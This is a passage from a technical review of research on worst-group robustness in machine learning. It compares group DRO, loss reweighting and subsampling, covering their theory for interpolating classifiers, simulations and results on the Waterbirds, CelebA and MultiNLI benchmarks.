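The 0.5 is noise in group 2 that no model could remove. If group 2 has weight q_2, the weighted loss is lowest at θ = q_2. Equal weights give θ = 0.5 and losses of 0.25 and 0.75. Group DRO gives θ = 0.75, where both losses are 0.5625, so the right weights are 0.25 for group 1 and 0.75 for group 2. Equal weights would be right if there were no noise, and all the weight should go to group 2 if the noise were 1 or more. The right weights depend on how hard each group is at the solution, not on group size. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that finding the weights means solving the DRO problem in another form, and they regard weighting by inverse group size as a rule of thumb.

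Neural networks have non-convex losses, so there may be no weights for which group-weighted training gives the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Any weighted loss is instead lowest at θ_1 or θ_2, depending on which point has more weight, and both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

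Suppose, for example, that the losses on the two points are both 0.6 at θ*, 0.1 and 1.0 at θ_1, and 1.0 and 0.1 at θ_2. With equal weights, θ_1 and θ_2 have an average loss of 0.55, which is lower than the 0.6 of θ*. Unequal weights lower the average further for either θ_1 or θ_2 and leave θ* at 0.6, so no weights select θ*. This could not happen if the losses were convex. Halfway between θ_1 and θ_2, the loss on each point would then be at most 0.55, the mean of 0.1 and 1.0, so θ* would no longer have the lowest worst-case loss.

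Sagawa and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, some weights still make θ* a stationary point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point need not be a minimum, so weighted training might not stay there. The counterexample proves that group DRO can reach solutions that group-weighted ERM cannot, but it does not show how often this happens in real networks.

### Models that fit every training example

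In the one-parameter example, a lower loss on one group means a higher loss on the other. An interpolating model has enough capacity to avoid this trade-off. Losses are never negative, so if their weighted mean is zero and all the weights are positive, every loss is zero, and so is the largest group loss. Any parameters that bring the ERM objective to zero therefore also minimise the objectives of group-weighted ERM and group DRO. A large network has many such solutions, and which one it reaches depends on the training algorithm, whose tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

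The best-understood case is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y x·θ and the label y is 1 or −1. Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some θ classifies every example correctly. Making such a θ longer always reduces the loss, so its length R grows without limit and only its direction settles. Let m_i be the margin of example i, its distance from the decision boundary. Once R is large, the weighted loss is approximately

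$$\sum_i w_i e^{-R m_i}=\sum_i e^{-R\,(m_i-\ln w_i/R)}$$

A weight of w_i therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln(w_i)/R. The largest Waterbirds weight is 62 times the smallest, and ln(62) is 4.1, so the difference in weight is equivalent to a difference in margin of 0.41 when R is 10 and 0.004 when R is 1,000. The effect vanishes as R tends to infinity. Because the exponential makes the smallest margins dominate the sum, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

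Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and copies do not change which boundary is furthest from the data. They credit Soudry and colleagues with the unweighted result, and Xu, Ye and Ruan with its extension to arbitrary positive weights.

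The argument does not cover a weight of zero, which is equivalent to deleting the example. Deleting an example close to the boundary removes a constraint, so the maximum-margin boundary can move. Group subsampling can therefore change an interpolating linear classifier in a way that no set of positive weights can.

#### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a result about fixed weights may not apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses every method that assigns weights to the training examples at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These methods include ERM, group-weighted ERM and group DRO.

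Zhai and colleagues' proof is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and the squared loss. The gradient for example i is a multiple of its input x_i, so the total change in θ is a linear combination of the training inputs, however a method weights its steps. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such change fits all the labels. Every method that starts from the same θ and reaches zero training loss therefore ends at the same parameters. They check this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and find that ERM, group-weighted ERM and group DRO all converge to the same parameters.

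Training is guaranteed to reach zero loss if the learning rate is small and the example weights settle to fixed, nonzero values. Under the same conditions, the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier. Group DRO usually meets the condition on weights, since its weights stop changing once the group losses reach zero. The group adjustment would violate this condition, because it keeps moving weight to the smallest group and the weights of the larger groups shrink towards zero. The theorem does not cover subsampling, because subsampling gives the discarded examples a weight of zero from the start.

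Zhai and colleagues also cover fully connected neural networks trained with the squared loss. As the layers become wider, the difference between a reweighted network's predictions and an ERM network's predictions shrinks to zero. This happens because a very wide network's internal features hardly change during training, so it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They prove no such result for unregularised networks with the logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds.

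An L2 penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data. For a wide network trained with the squared loss, if the penalised training loss still falls below a small ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, while a coefficient of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led them to different solutions.

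Benchmark networks have finite width and pretrained features, use the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes) and train for a limited time, so none of these theorems strictly applies to them. The results of Sagawa and colleagues for networks trained to near-perfect training accuracy only partly fit the prediction. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 60.0% and group DRO 76.9%, although both classified every training image correctly.

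#### Losses on which weights keep their effect

Wang and colleagues trace the failure of weighting to the exponential tail of the logistic and cross-entropy losses, and not to interpolation itself. They propose a loss that falls more slowly once an example is safely on the correct side of the boundary:

$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{(z-\beta+1)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{for } z\ge\beta$$

Below β, an ordinary loss such as a scaled logistic takes over. With a long θ, example i contributes approximately

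$$\frac{w_i}{(R\,m_i)^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{R^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{w_i}{m_i^{\alpha}}$$

The factor 1/R^α is the same for every example, so it does not affect which direction is best. A weight of 62 therefore affects the direction as much when R is 1,000 as when it is 10. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i/m_i^α, which gives larger margins to examples with larger weights.

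They then compare test errors in a model with far more features than examples, where each class is a cluster and one class is r times as common as the other. When the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% on a balanced test set. The new loss with α = 1 can bring the error close to zero if the rare class has a weight between r³/2 and 2r³. For a ratio of 10 to 1, that is a weight of 500 to 2,000, whereas the likelihood ratio is only 10. The weight must be this large because the proof relies on the two classes exerting a similar total pull on θ throughout training, and the relative pull of the rare class grows only with the cube root of its weight.

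Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 2% of the CelebA training set, which left 33 images in the smallest group. They trained networks without regularisation and continued after training accuracy reached 100%. Group weights had little effect with cross-entropy, but with the polynomially tailed loss they raised accuracy on a group-balanced test set, and squaring the weights raised it further. This is consistent with the theorem that Zhai and colleagues proved for the logistic loss, and they name a polynomial tail as one way to avoid the problem. However, standard implementations of the three remedies use cross-entropy, so their weights can still have little effect on an interpolating model.

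### When discarding examples moves the boundary the right way

Wang and colleagues also found that cross-entropy with subsampling was a strong baseline for interpolating networks. Deleting examples can move a maximum-margin boundary, but this does not explain why the move should help. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) show in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that whether it helps depends on the tails of the data, meaning how often examples fall far from the centre of their group.

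The argument uses the convex hull of each class, the smallest convex region that contains all its training examples. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two hulls. Positive weights don't change the hulls, but deleting examples can shrink them.

In a simple example, a single feature is normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −4 in the common class and 4 in the rare one. The training set has 1,000 common examples and 10 rare ones. The largest of 1,000 draws lies on average 3.24 above the mean, so the common class extends to about −0.76. The smallest of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 below the mean, so the rare class extends only to about 2.46. The boundary halfway between these two edges is at 0.85, too close to the rare class. It misclassifies about 0.08% of rare cases, compared with 0.003% for a boundary at zero. Discarding 990 common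 examples moves the edge of that class to about −2.46 and the boundary to zero on average, though its exact position depends on which examples remain.

If the data are instead uniformly distributed, a larger sample extends hardly any further than a smaller one, because both soon come close to the fixed ends of their ranges. The boundary is therefore nearly central even when no data are discarded. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the full data sometimes give a better boundary than the subsampled data in this case, so subsampling cannot be guaranteed to do better.

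Chaudhuri and colleagues model the groups with one feature that indicates the label and another that indicates the spurious attribute. All four groups have the same shape and differ only in their centres. If the majority group of a class spreads far enough beyond the minority group to surround it, the minority examples lie inside the majority group's convex hull and have no influence on the boundary. The classifier then uses the spurious feature just as it would if the minority groups were absent. Subsampling makes the spread of the groups similar again, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that it lowers the worst-group error with high probability. When the difference in spread vanishes as the sample size grows, as with uniform data, training on the full data produces a classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

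The theorem covers only a mild reliance on the spurious feature, because the majority can surround the minority only if their centres are close together, which also limits how much weight the feature receives. In the paper's example with normal distributions, if the minority group has 100 examples and the majority 10,000, the condition holds only when the spurious feature's weight is less than about 12% of the label feature's. The guaranteed gains for imbalanced classes are also modest. The ratio between the two error bounds grows with the class ratio to the power of 1/12, so making the rare class a thousand times rarer multiplies the ratio between the bounds by only about 1.8.

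Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real features. They reduced the last-layer features of a network trained on Waterbirds to four components that hold about 99% of the variance. A linear classifier trained on all the data reached 66% worst-group accuracy, and one trained on a balanced subsample reached 89%. The distribution of the leading component within each group had visible tails and did not look uniform. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment did not vary the tails while holding everything else fixed, so other mechanisms could have produced the same gain.

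### How large the weights should be in a small sample

Weights do affect a model that cannot fit every training example, and the question is then how large to make them. The regression analysis by Holstege and colleagues, introduced above, answers it for two groups that share their slopes but have different intercepts, a_0 and a_1. The model has only one intercept. If group 1 receives a share p of the total weight, the fitted intercept is approximately p a_1 + (1 − p) a_0. It misses the true intercept of group 1 by (1 − p)(a_1 − a_0) and that of group 0 by p(a_1 − a_0). Averaging the squares over the test mix gives the part of the expected loss that comes from bias:

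$$B^2=\big[p_{\text{test}}(1-p)^2+(1-p_{\text{test}})p^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2$$

$$=\big[(p-p_{\text{test}})^2+p_{\text{test}}(1-p_{\text{test}})\big](a_1-a_0)^2$$

The other part comes from noise in the training data. With d features there are d + 1 coefficients to estimate, and unequal weights make each estimate less precise:

$$V=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[\frac{p^2}{p_{\text{train}}}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{\text{train}}}\right]$$

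$$=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n}\left[1+\frac{(p-p_{\text{train}})^2}{p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})}\right]$$

The bias is smallest when p equals the test share, and the variance is smallest when p equals the training share. Dropping the terms that do not depend on p and dividing by (a_1 − a_0)² leaves

$$(p-p_{\text{test}})^2+\eta\,(p-p_{\text{train}})^2$$

where η is the ratio that appeared in the earlier formula for the best weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives that formula, $p^*=(p_{\text{test}}+\eta\,p_{\text{train}})/(1+\eta)$.

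The quantity η measures how much variance matters relative to bias. It is large when the data are noisy, there are many features, the sample is small or one group is very rare, and small when the groups differ strongly.

Suppose that the majority group makes up 90% of the training data and half of the test data, that the noise variance and the gap between intercepts are both 1, and that there are 100 features. With 1,000 examples, η is 1.12 and the majority should keep about 71% of the total weight. With 10,000 examples, η is 0.11 and the best share is 54%, close to full correction. The same approximation gives the expected squared error of each method, not counting the noise in the test labels:

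| Method | Majority's share of the weight | Error, n = 1,000 | Error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted regression | 90% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Best weights | 71% and 54% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood-ratio weights | 50% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Subsampling | 50% | 0.76 | 0.30 |

No model with a single intercept can have an error below 0.25 here. In the smaller sample, full weighting is slightly worse than no weighting, and subsampling is much worse, because it leaves 200 examples to estimate 101 coefficients. The approximation assumes a large sample, so the figure for subsampling is rough. In the larger sample, all three corrections for the shift clearly beat unweighted regression, and subsampling is only slightly worse than the other two.

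Holstege and colleagues find that the likelihood ratio is usually too large a weight, while Wang and colleagues find that it can be far too small. The first result is for a regression with more examples than features, where the weights have their full effect and the danger is variance. The second is for separable data with far more features than examples, where ordinary weights barely shift the decision boundary. A developer who took a weight of r³ from the separable case and used it on a small regression would put nearly all the weight on a few examples.

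### Effective sample size and the smallest group

The bracket in the variance term is the factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size. In the example with 1,000 examples, full weighting has an effective sample size of 360, compared with 200 for subsampling. For m equally weighted groups, the general formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

Subsampling has m × n_min examples. Even if every group except the smallest were infinitely large, n_eff could not exceed m² × n_min, so weighting can have at most m times the effective sample size of subsampling. On the benchmarks the advantage is between two and four times:

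| Data set | Training examples | Effective size, weighting | Effective size, subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 652 | 224 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 20,161 | 5,548 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 27,771 | 9,126 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 269,038 | 104,851 | 50,924 |

As before, these figures assume a fixed classifier whose losses vary equally in all groups. Group DRO has no single effective sample size because its weights change, but the figure would be 56 if it put all its weight on waterbirds on land.

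Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask whether any method could escape the limit that the smallest group imposes. They study two groups that are unequal in size in training and equal in size at test time, with a single feature between 0 and 1. Their setting is nonparametric, which here means that they assume almost nothing about the data except that the relevant probabilities change gradually with the feature. They measure minimax excess risk. Excess risk is how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier, and the minimax value is the excess risk that the best algorithm achieves on the distribution that is hardest for it.

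When the two groups are the two classes, they prove that this value is at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

The lower bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. Even with unlimited majority data, a learner must decide at each value of the feature whether the minority class is more likely there, and only minority examples can help with that. Chatterji and colleagues analyse a simple method that discards majority examples until the classes are equal in size, divides the range of the feature into about n_min^(1/3) intervals, and predicts the more frequent label in each. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3). Given the lower bound, no other algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

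The constants in the lower bound are loose. With 56 minority examples, the bound is an excess error of only 0.04 percentage points. The rate is more useful, and it implies that halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The theorem also does not show that weighting is worse than subsampling, because a method with two or four times the effective sample size could have a lower error at every sample size and still improve at the same rate.

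The result changes when the groups differ in their features but share the same relation between features and labels. Majority examples are then informative wherever the two groups overlap. Chatterji and colleagues define the overlap τ as one minus the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, so it is 0 for groups with no features in common and 1 for identical groups. The lower bound becomes

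$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

When the overlap τ is small, the number of minority examples again limits how well any method can do, and subsampling is optimal up to a constant. The threshold is roughly τ = n_min/n_maj. If the majority is 62 times as large as the minority, a method that uses all the data could do better than subsampling when the overlap is well above 1.6%.

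Chatterji and colleagues believe that real data sets seldom have enough overlap for this. Waterbirds strictly has none, because no photograph shows both a waterbird on land and a landbird on land. But a network can learn the shape of a gull from photographs taken at sea and recognise it in a forest. This transfer depends on structure that they deliberately left out of their theorem, and they conclude that a method must exploit such structure to beat subsampling.

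They also ran a small experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, starting from 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding only dogs raised the accuracy of networks trained with group weights by about 6 percentage points on a balanced test set. Adding only cats brought little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. Networks trained by group DRO followed a similar pattern.

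This optimality result is compatible with the finding of Chaudhuri and colleagues that discarding data strictly helps. They compare subsampling with a maximum-margin classifier trained on all the data, which positive weights cannot correct, while Chatterji and colleagues compare it with every possible algorithm. The optimality result is also compatible with the poor performance of subsampling in the small regression above. Both groups in that regression have the same slopes, so majority examples help to estimate them. A linear model uses this shared structure, which is absent from the nonparametric setting.

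Rolf and colleagues propose a formula that makes the role of shared structure explicit. They model the error on group g as

$$\text{error}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-a}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-b}+\delta_g$$

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the size of the whole training set, a and b are positive exponents, and δ_g is the error that remains however much data there is. (The constants σ_g and τ_g are specific to this formula.) Subsampling Waterbirds leaves n_g at 56 for waterbirds on land but reduces n from 4,795 to 224. If the group learns little from the others, τ_g is small and the loss of data costs little. If the groups share most of what there is to learn, the cost can be large. A network that acquired general visual features in pretraining has less left to learn from the discarded images, which would favour subsampling. The formula has no term for the harm that majority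 examples do by pulling the boundary towards the minority, so it cannot show the benefit of discarding them.

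## Experiments on simulated data and on model size

The theorems on interpolating models describe the limit that training approaches if it runs indefinitely, and most cover only linear models. Experiments show how fast real networks approach that limit and how badly the resulting classifiers do on rare groups.

### How the effect of weights fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the loss by class, not by group, at ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, networks with a larger weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs without regularisation, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs.

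Networks trained with different weightings also gave similar answers on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine training runs, and on average 82% of these votes agreed on the label of a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. Voting averages out some of the randomness, so these similar figures do not rule out a small effect of the weighting.

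The effect of the weights faded slowly, and the fading began long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, but its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights can therefore still affect a model's predictions after a training run of ordinary length.

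An L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, preserved some of the weights' effect, as the maximum-margin argument would suggest. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, does not limit the parameters in this way and did not preserve the effect. After 1,000 epochs, the weights still affected a residual network (ResNet) with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. This effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the batch normalisation, and they could not fully explain why.

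Byrd and Lipton also tested whether the weights had little effect only because the two classes were equally common and easy to separate. They flipped 5% of the training labels, and the weights still had little effect. When they discarded images from one class to make it rare, the network classified more test images as the common class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the main experiments and reached the same overall conclusion.

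### Larger models trained with group weights

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), three of whom had helped build Waterbirds, varied the size of the model and gave every group the same total weight in the loss. They report worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

The CelebA experiments used a ten-layer ResNet whose width, the number of channels in each layer, ranged from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had the lowest worst-group error on test images, 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error above 60%, which is worse than guessing.

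On Waterbirds they converted each image into fixed features with a pretrained network, formed up to 10,000 random combinations of those features, and fitted an unregularised logistic regression to them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 combinations. Among the models that fitted the training data perfectly, the lowest was 42.4%. On both data sets the average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have picked a large model.

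The small models did well on the rare groups partly because they could not fit all the training data. Their worst-group training errors were 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds, so to reduce the loss on a heavily weighted group, they had to learn a pattern that held across that group. The drawback was a higher average error, which was 11.3% for the narrow CelebA network, compared with 4.6% for the widest network trained by ERM.

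Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM without group weights performed poorly at every model size, with worst-group errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Group weights therefore helped the small models a great deal but barely helped the interpolating ones. In these experiments, increasing model size did harm mainly by removing the benefit of weighting.

### A simulation with adjustable groups

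Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training points so that they could change one property of the groups while holding the rest fixed, which photographs do not allow. Each point has a label y and a spurious attribute a, each of which is 1 or −1. The two agree in 90% of the points, which gives two majority groups of 1,350 points each and two minority groups of 150 each.

The inputs are 200 noisy numbers. The first 100 form the core feature and are normally distributed around y with a variance of 100. The other 100 form the spurious feature and are normally distributed around a with a variance of 1. The ratio of the variances is the spurious-to-core information ratio:

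$$r=\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

Here r is 100. Averaging the 100 core numbers gives y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier based on them alone is wrong at least 15.9% of the time in every group. The noise in the average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so that average almost perfectly identifies a. A classifier based on it would be right on 90% of the training points and wrong on every minority point.

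The models were again logistic regressions on random combinations of the inputs, trained with equal total weight on each group. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit the training data. Very large models had lower average error than small ones, but their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious feature was responsible for the large models' high worst-group error.

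They then varied the majority share and the information ratio separately, and found that large models did worse than small ones only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough. With a majority share of 50%, the large models had a lower worst-group error than every small one. Raising the share to 99% increased the harm from model size. At a share of 90%, small models beat large ones only when the information ratio was about 1 or more.

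### Why memorising fewer examples can favour the spurious feature

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends towards whichever solution requires less memorisation. An interpolating model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the minority points, for example by exploiting accidental noise in their inputs, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every point, in any group, for which that feature is misleading.

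A rough count for the simulation shows how this works. It assumes that a classifier uses only one of the two features and memorises each point on which that feature gives the wrong label.

| Majority share | Information ratio r | Points to memorise with the spurious feature | Points to memorise with the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 30 | 476 |
| 90% | 100 | 300 | 476 |
| 70% | 100 | 900 | 476 |
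| 50% | 100 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 90% | 1 | 681 | 476 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1,202 | 476 |

The count correctly predicts the direction of both properties' effects, but not the exact threshold. At a ratio of 1, the count favours the core feature, but increasing model size already begins to do harm in the simulation. A real classifier can combine the features, and it may also need to memorise points that are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it.

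Sagawa and colleagues make the argument precise for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number N of pure noise features. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of different training points are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one point's noise vector to the parameters θ therefore changes that point's score but hardly changes the score of any other point.

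Let v be the squared length of a point's noise vector. Adding α times this vector to θ changes the point's score by αv and adds about α²v to the squared length of θ. Changing the score by c therefore requires α = c/v and adds about c²/v to the squared length. These amounts add up over the memorised points.

The maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest θ that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Less memorisation therefore means a shorter θ. For suitable constants k₁, k₂ and k₃, the paper proves that some separating classifier without the core feature, and every separating classifier without the spurious feature, satisfy

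$$\|\theta_{\text{spurious}}\|^2\le k_1+\frac{k_2\,n_{\text{minority}}}{v},\qquad \|\theta_{\text{core}}\|^2\ge\frac{k_3\,n}{v}$$

where n_minority counts the points in both minority groups and n counts all points. The first bound grows only with the minority, while the second grows with the whole data set, so a rare enough minority makes the spurious solution shorter. Group weights do not appear in either bound, because positive weights leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged.

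The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the features. It requires a majority share of at least 2,000/2,001, a noisy core feature, an almost noiseless spurious feature and at least 100 minority points. Under these conditions, if there are enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds with high probability. With no noise features, unlimited data and the same majority share, group-weighted training gives a worst-group error below one quarter.

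These conditions are extreme. A minority of 100 points would need a majority of at least 200,000, whereas Waterbirds has 240 minority and 4,555 majority images. The theorem proves that the mechanism can cause the failure, but it does not estimate the error on Waterbirds.

### Subsampling in large models

If memorisation is the problem, discarding majority examples should help. A balanced subset of the simulated data has 600 points. (The paper gives the retained share as 10%, but its group sizes imply 20%.) By the same rough count, a classifier that used the spurious feature would have to memorise 300 of these points, and one that used the core feature only about 95. Group weights keep all 3,000 points, so they do not change how many points each classifier would have to memorise.

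Subsampling had the predicted effect on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data: larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. The results on CelebA were:

| Training method | Model | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-weighted ERM | Narrowest network | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Group subsampling | Interpolating network | 15.1% | 11.1% |

Subsampling cut the worst-group error by more than 10 percentage points, even though it discarded nearly all of the training images. It did better partly because the group-weighted networks were only weakly regularised; a strong L2 penalty reduced the worst-group error of the large group-weighted networks. The comparison cannot distinguish the memorisation account from that of Chaudhuri and colleagues, who attribute the benefit of discarding data to the tails of each group. Under both accounts, subsampling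 should move the boundary of an interpolating classifier in the right direction.

### When the core feature is clean but harder to use

In the simulation, the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature in real data might instead be accurate but complex, and that this complexity might keep training from favouring it. A toy problem from Idrissi and colleagues comes close to this case.

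The simulated data have one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. A classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify about one point in 100 billion, so it would have almost nothing to memorise. However, the spurious feature is multiplied by 4 and the noise features by 20, which makes both easier to use. ERM learned the spurious feature, memorised the minority points and had poor worst-group accuracy.

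The length of θ explains this result better than the number of memorised points, because it also depends on how much each point adds. Separating the classes with the core feature takes a parameter of about 1, which contributes about 1 to the squared length of θ. The spurious feature needs a parameter of only about 0.25, which contributes about 0.06. Each noise vector has a squared length of about 10,800, so memorising a minority point adds only about 0.0004. Even with 100 such points, the spurious solution has a squared length of about 0.1, compared with about 1 for the core solution.

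Idrissi and colleagues tracked worst-group accuracy over 100 training iterations, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy rose and stayed high with subsampling, but with group-balanced sampling it reached a good level and then declined, so the result depended on stopping at the right time. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of importance weighting fades as training continues.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, used a similar design to test whether a spurious feature does harm without memorisation. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of training examples, and they scaled up its feature by a factor of 5. With no noise features, ERM first learned the spurious feature. The remaining errors on the minority then moved the boundary towards the core feature, and the model did well on new minority examples. With noise features, the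 model memorised the minority examples instead, which brought its training loss to zero and left no errors to move the boundary towards the core feature.

They also prove a version of this result for linear models with a vanishing L2 penalty and unlimited data. If the spurious feature is scaled up enough and there are enough noise features, the classifier predicts the spurious attribute for every new example. The theorem assumes only that the attribute matches the label in more than 50.1% of the training data, compared with 99.95% in the earlier theorem. The threshold is lower because the spurious feature is scaled up here but not in the earlier theorem.

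In a small logistic regression, Bayat and colleagues confirmed that weighting changes the path of training but not its end point. They then shifted the scores of some examples by a fixed amount multiplied by the norm of the parameter vector. Because this shift grows with the parameters, its influence does not fade, and training ended at a different classifier.

Simulations like these can show that a cause is sufficient, because the researcher changes one property and leaves the others alone. They don't show whether the same cause operates in photographs, where groups may also differ in label noise or in how hard their members are to recognise, and where nobody can directly measure the information ratio of a bird and its background.

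Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a network trained on Waterbirds. They estimated each training image's self-influence, which is how much the network's confidence in the image's correct label would fall if the image were left out of training. Under ERM, images from the minority groups had higher self-influence than those from the majority groups. Memorisation would produce this difference, but some difference would appear even in a network that had learned the right features, because leaving out a rare image removes a larger share of the evidence about its group.

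### Larger models trained without group weights

The results on group weights led some researchers to suspect that large models in general have worse worst-group performance. Pham, Chan and colleagues tested this for ERM, the usual choice when group labels are missing, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, and trained each model until it fitted all or nearly all of the training data.

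Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of the settings tested. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer ResNet cut worst-group error by about 18%. Size made little difference on CelebA. It also made little difference for models that started from random parameters, which suggests that the gains came from better pretrained features and not from extra capacity alone.

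This is consistent with the finding of Sagawa and colleagues, which was about group-weighted training. They too found that ERM performed poorly at every model size, with no sign that larger models made it worse. ERM still performed poorly in the new experiments, where Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. They recommend group DRO where group labels exist. *AGRO* (2022) likewise found that larger and better pretrained models raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but left the gap between them unchanged.

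*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses ERM theoretically in a regression setting with two groups, and also finds that a larger model generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority. In the same setting, subsampling the majority provably helps once there are more parameters than examples.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, found that in certain settings a large network learns good features but still predicts badly on rare groups, because only its final classification layer is biased against them. They corrected this bias after ordinary training, either by refitting that layer or by changing the threshold at which the network assigns a class. With such a correction, larger models could improve both average and worst-group performance.

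All of these experiments used networks that were typical between about 2015 and 2021 and are small by current standards. The largest gains from size came from pretraining, which is now done on a much larger scale, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. For example, the narrow CelebA network was the best group-weighted model in its experiment, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, but Idrissi and colleagues later reached 79.7% on CelebA with a tuned, pretrained ResNet and plain ERM.

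## Direct comparisons on the standard benchmarks

Three studies have compared group-weighted ERM with group DRO on the same benchmarks, and two of them also included group subsampling. In each study, group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of these methods on MultiNLI. On the other data sets, the ranking varied and the differences were mostly small.

All three studies used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for photographs and BERT for text. They started from pretrained versions and chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their designs differ in other ways:

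| | Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | Idrissi and colleagues (2022) | Holstege and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each method trains | Whole network | Whole network | Last layer only |
| Form of group weighting | Group-balanced sampling | Group-balanced sampling | Weighted loss |
| Settings tried per image data set | 3, or 8 for group DRO | 50 for every method | 8, or up to 44 for group DRO |
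| Training runs per setting | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Error bars | Standard deviation from the size of the test group | Standard deviation across runs | Standard error across runs |
| Waterbirds validation set | Balanced | Balanced | As skewed as the training set |

Trying more settings for a method gives a better chance of finding a good one, and the first and third studies tried more settings for group DRO than for the other methods.

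### Group DRO and group-balanced sampling

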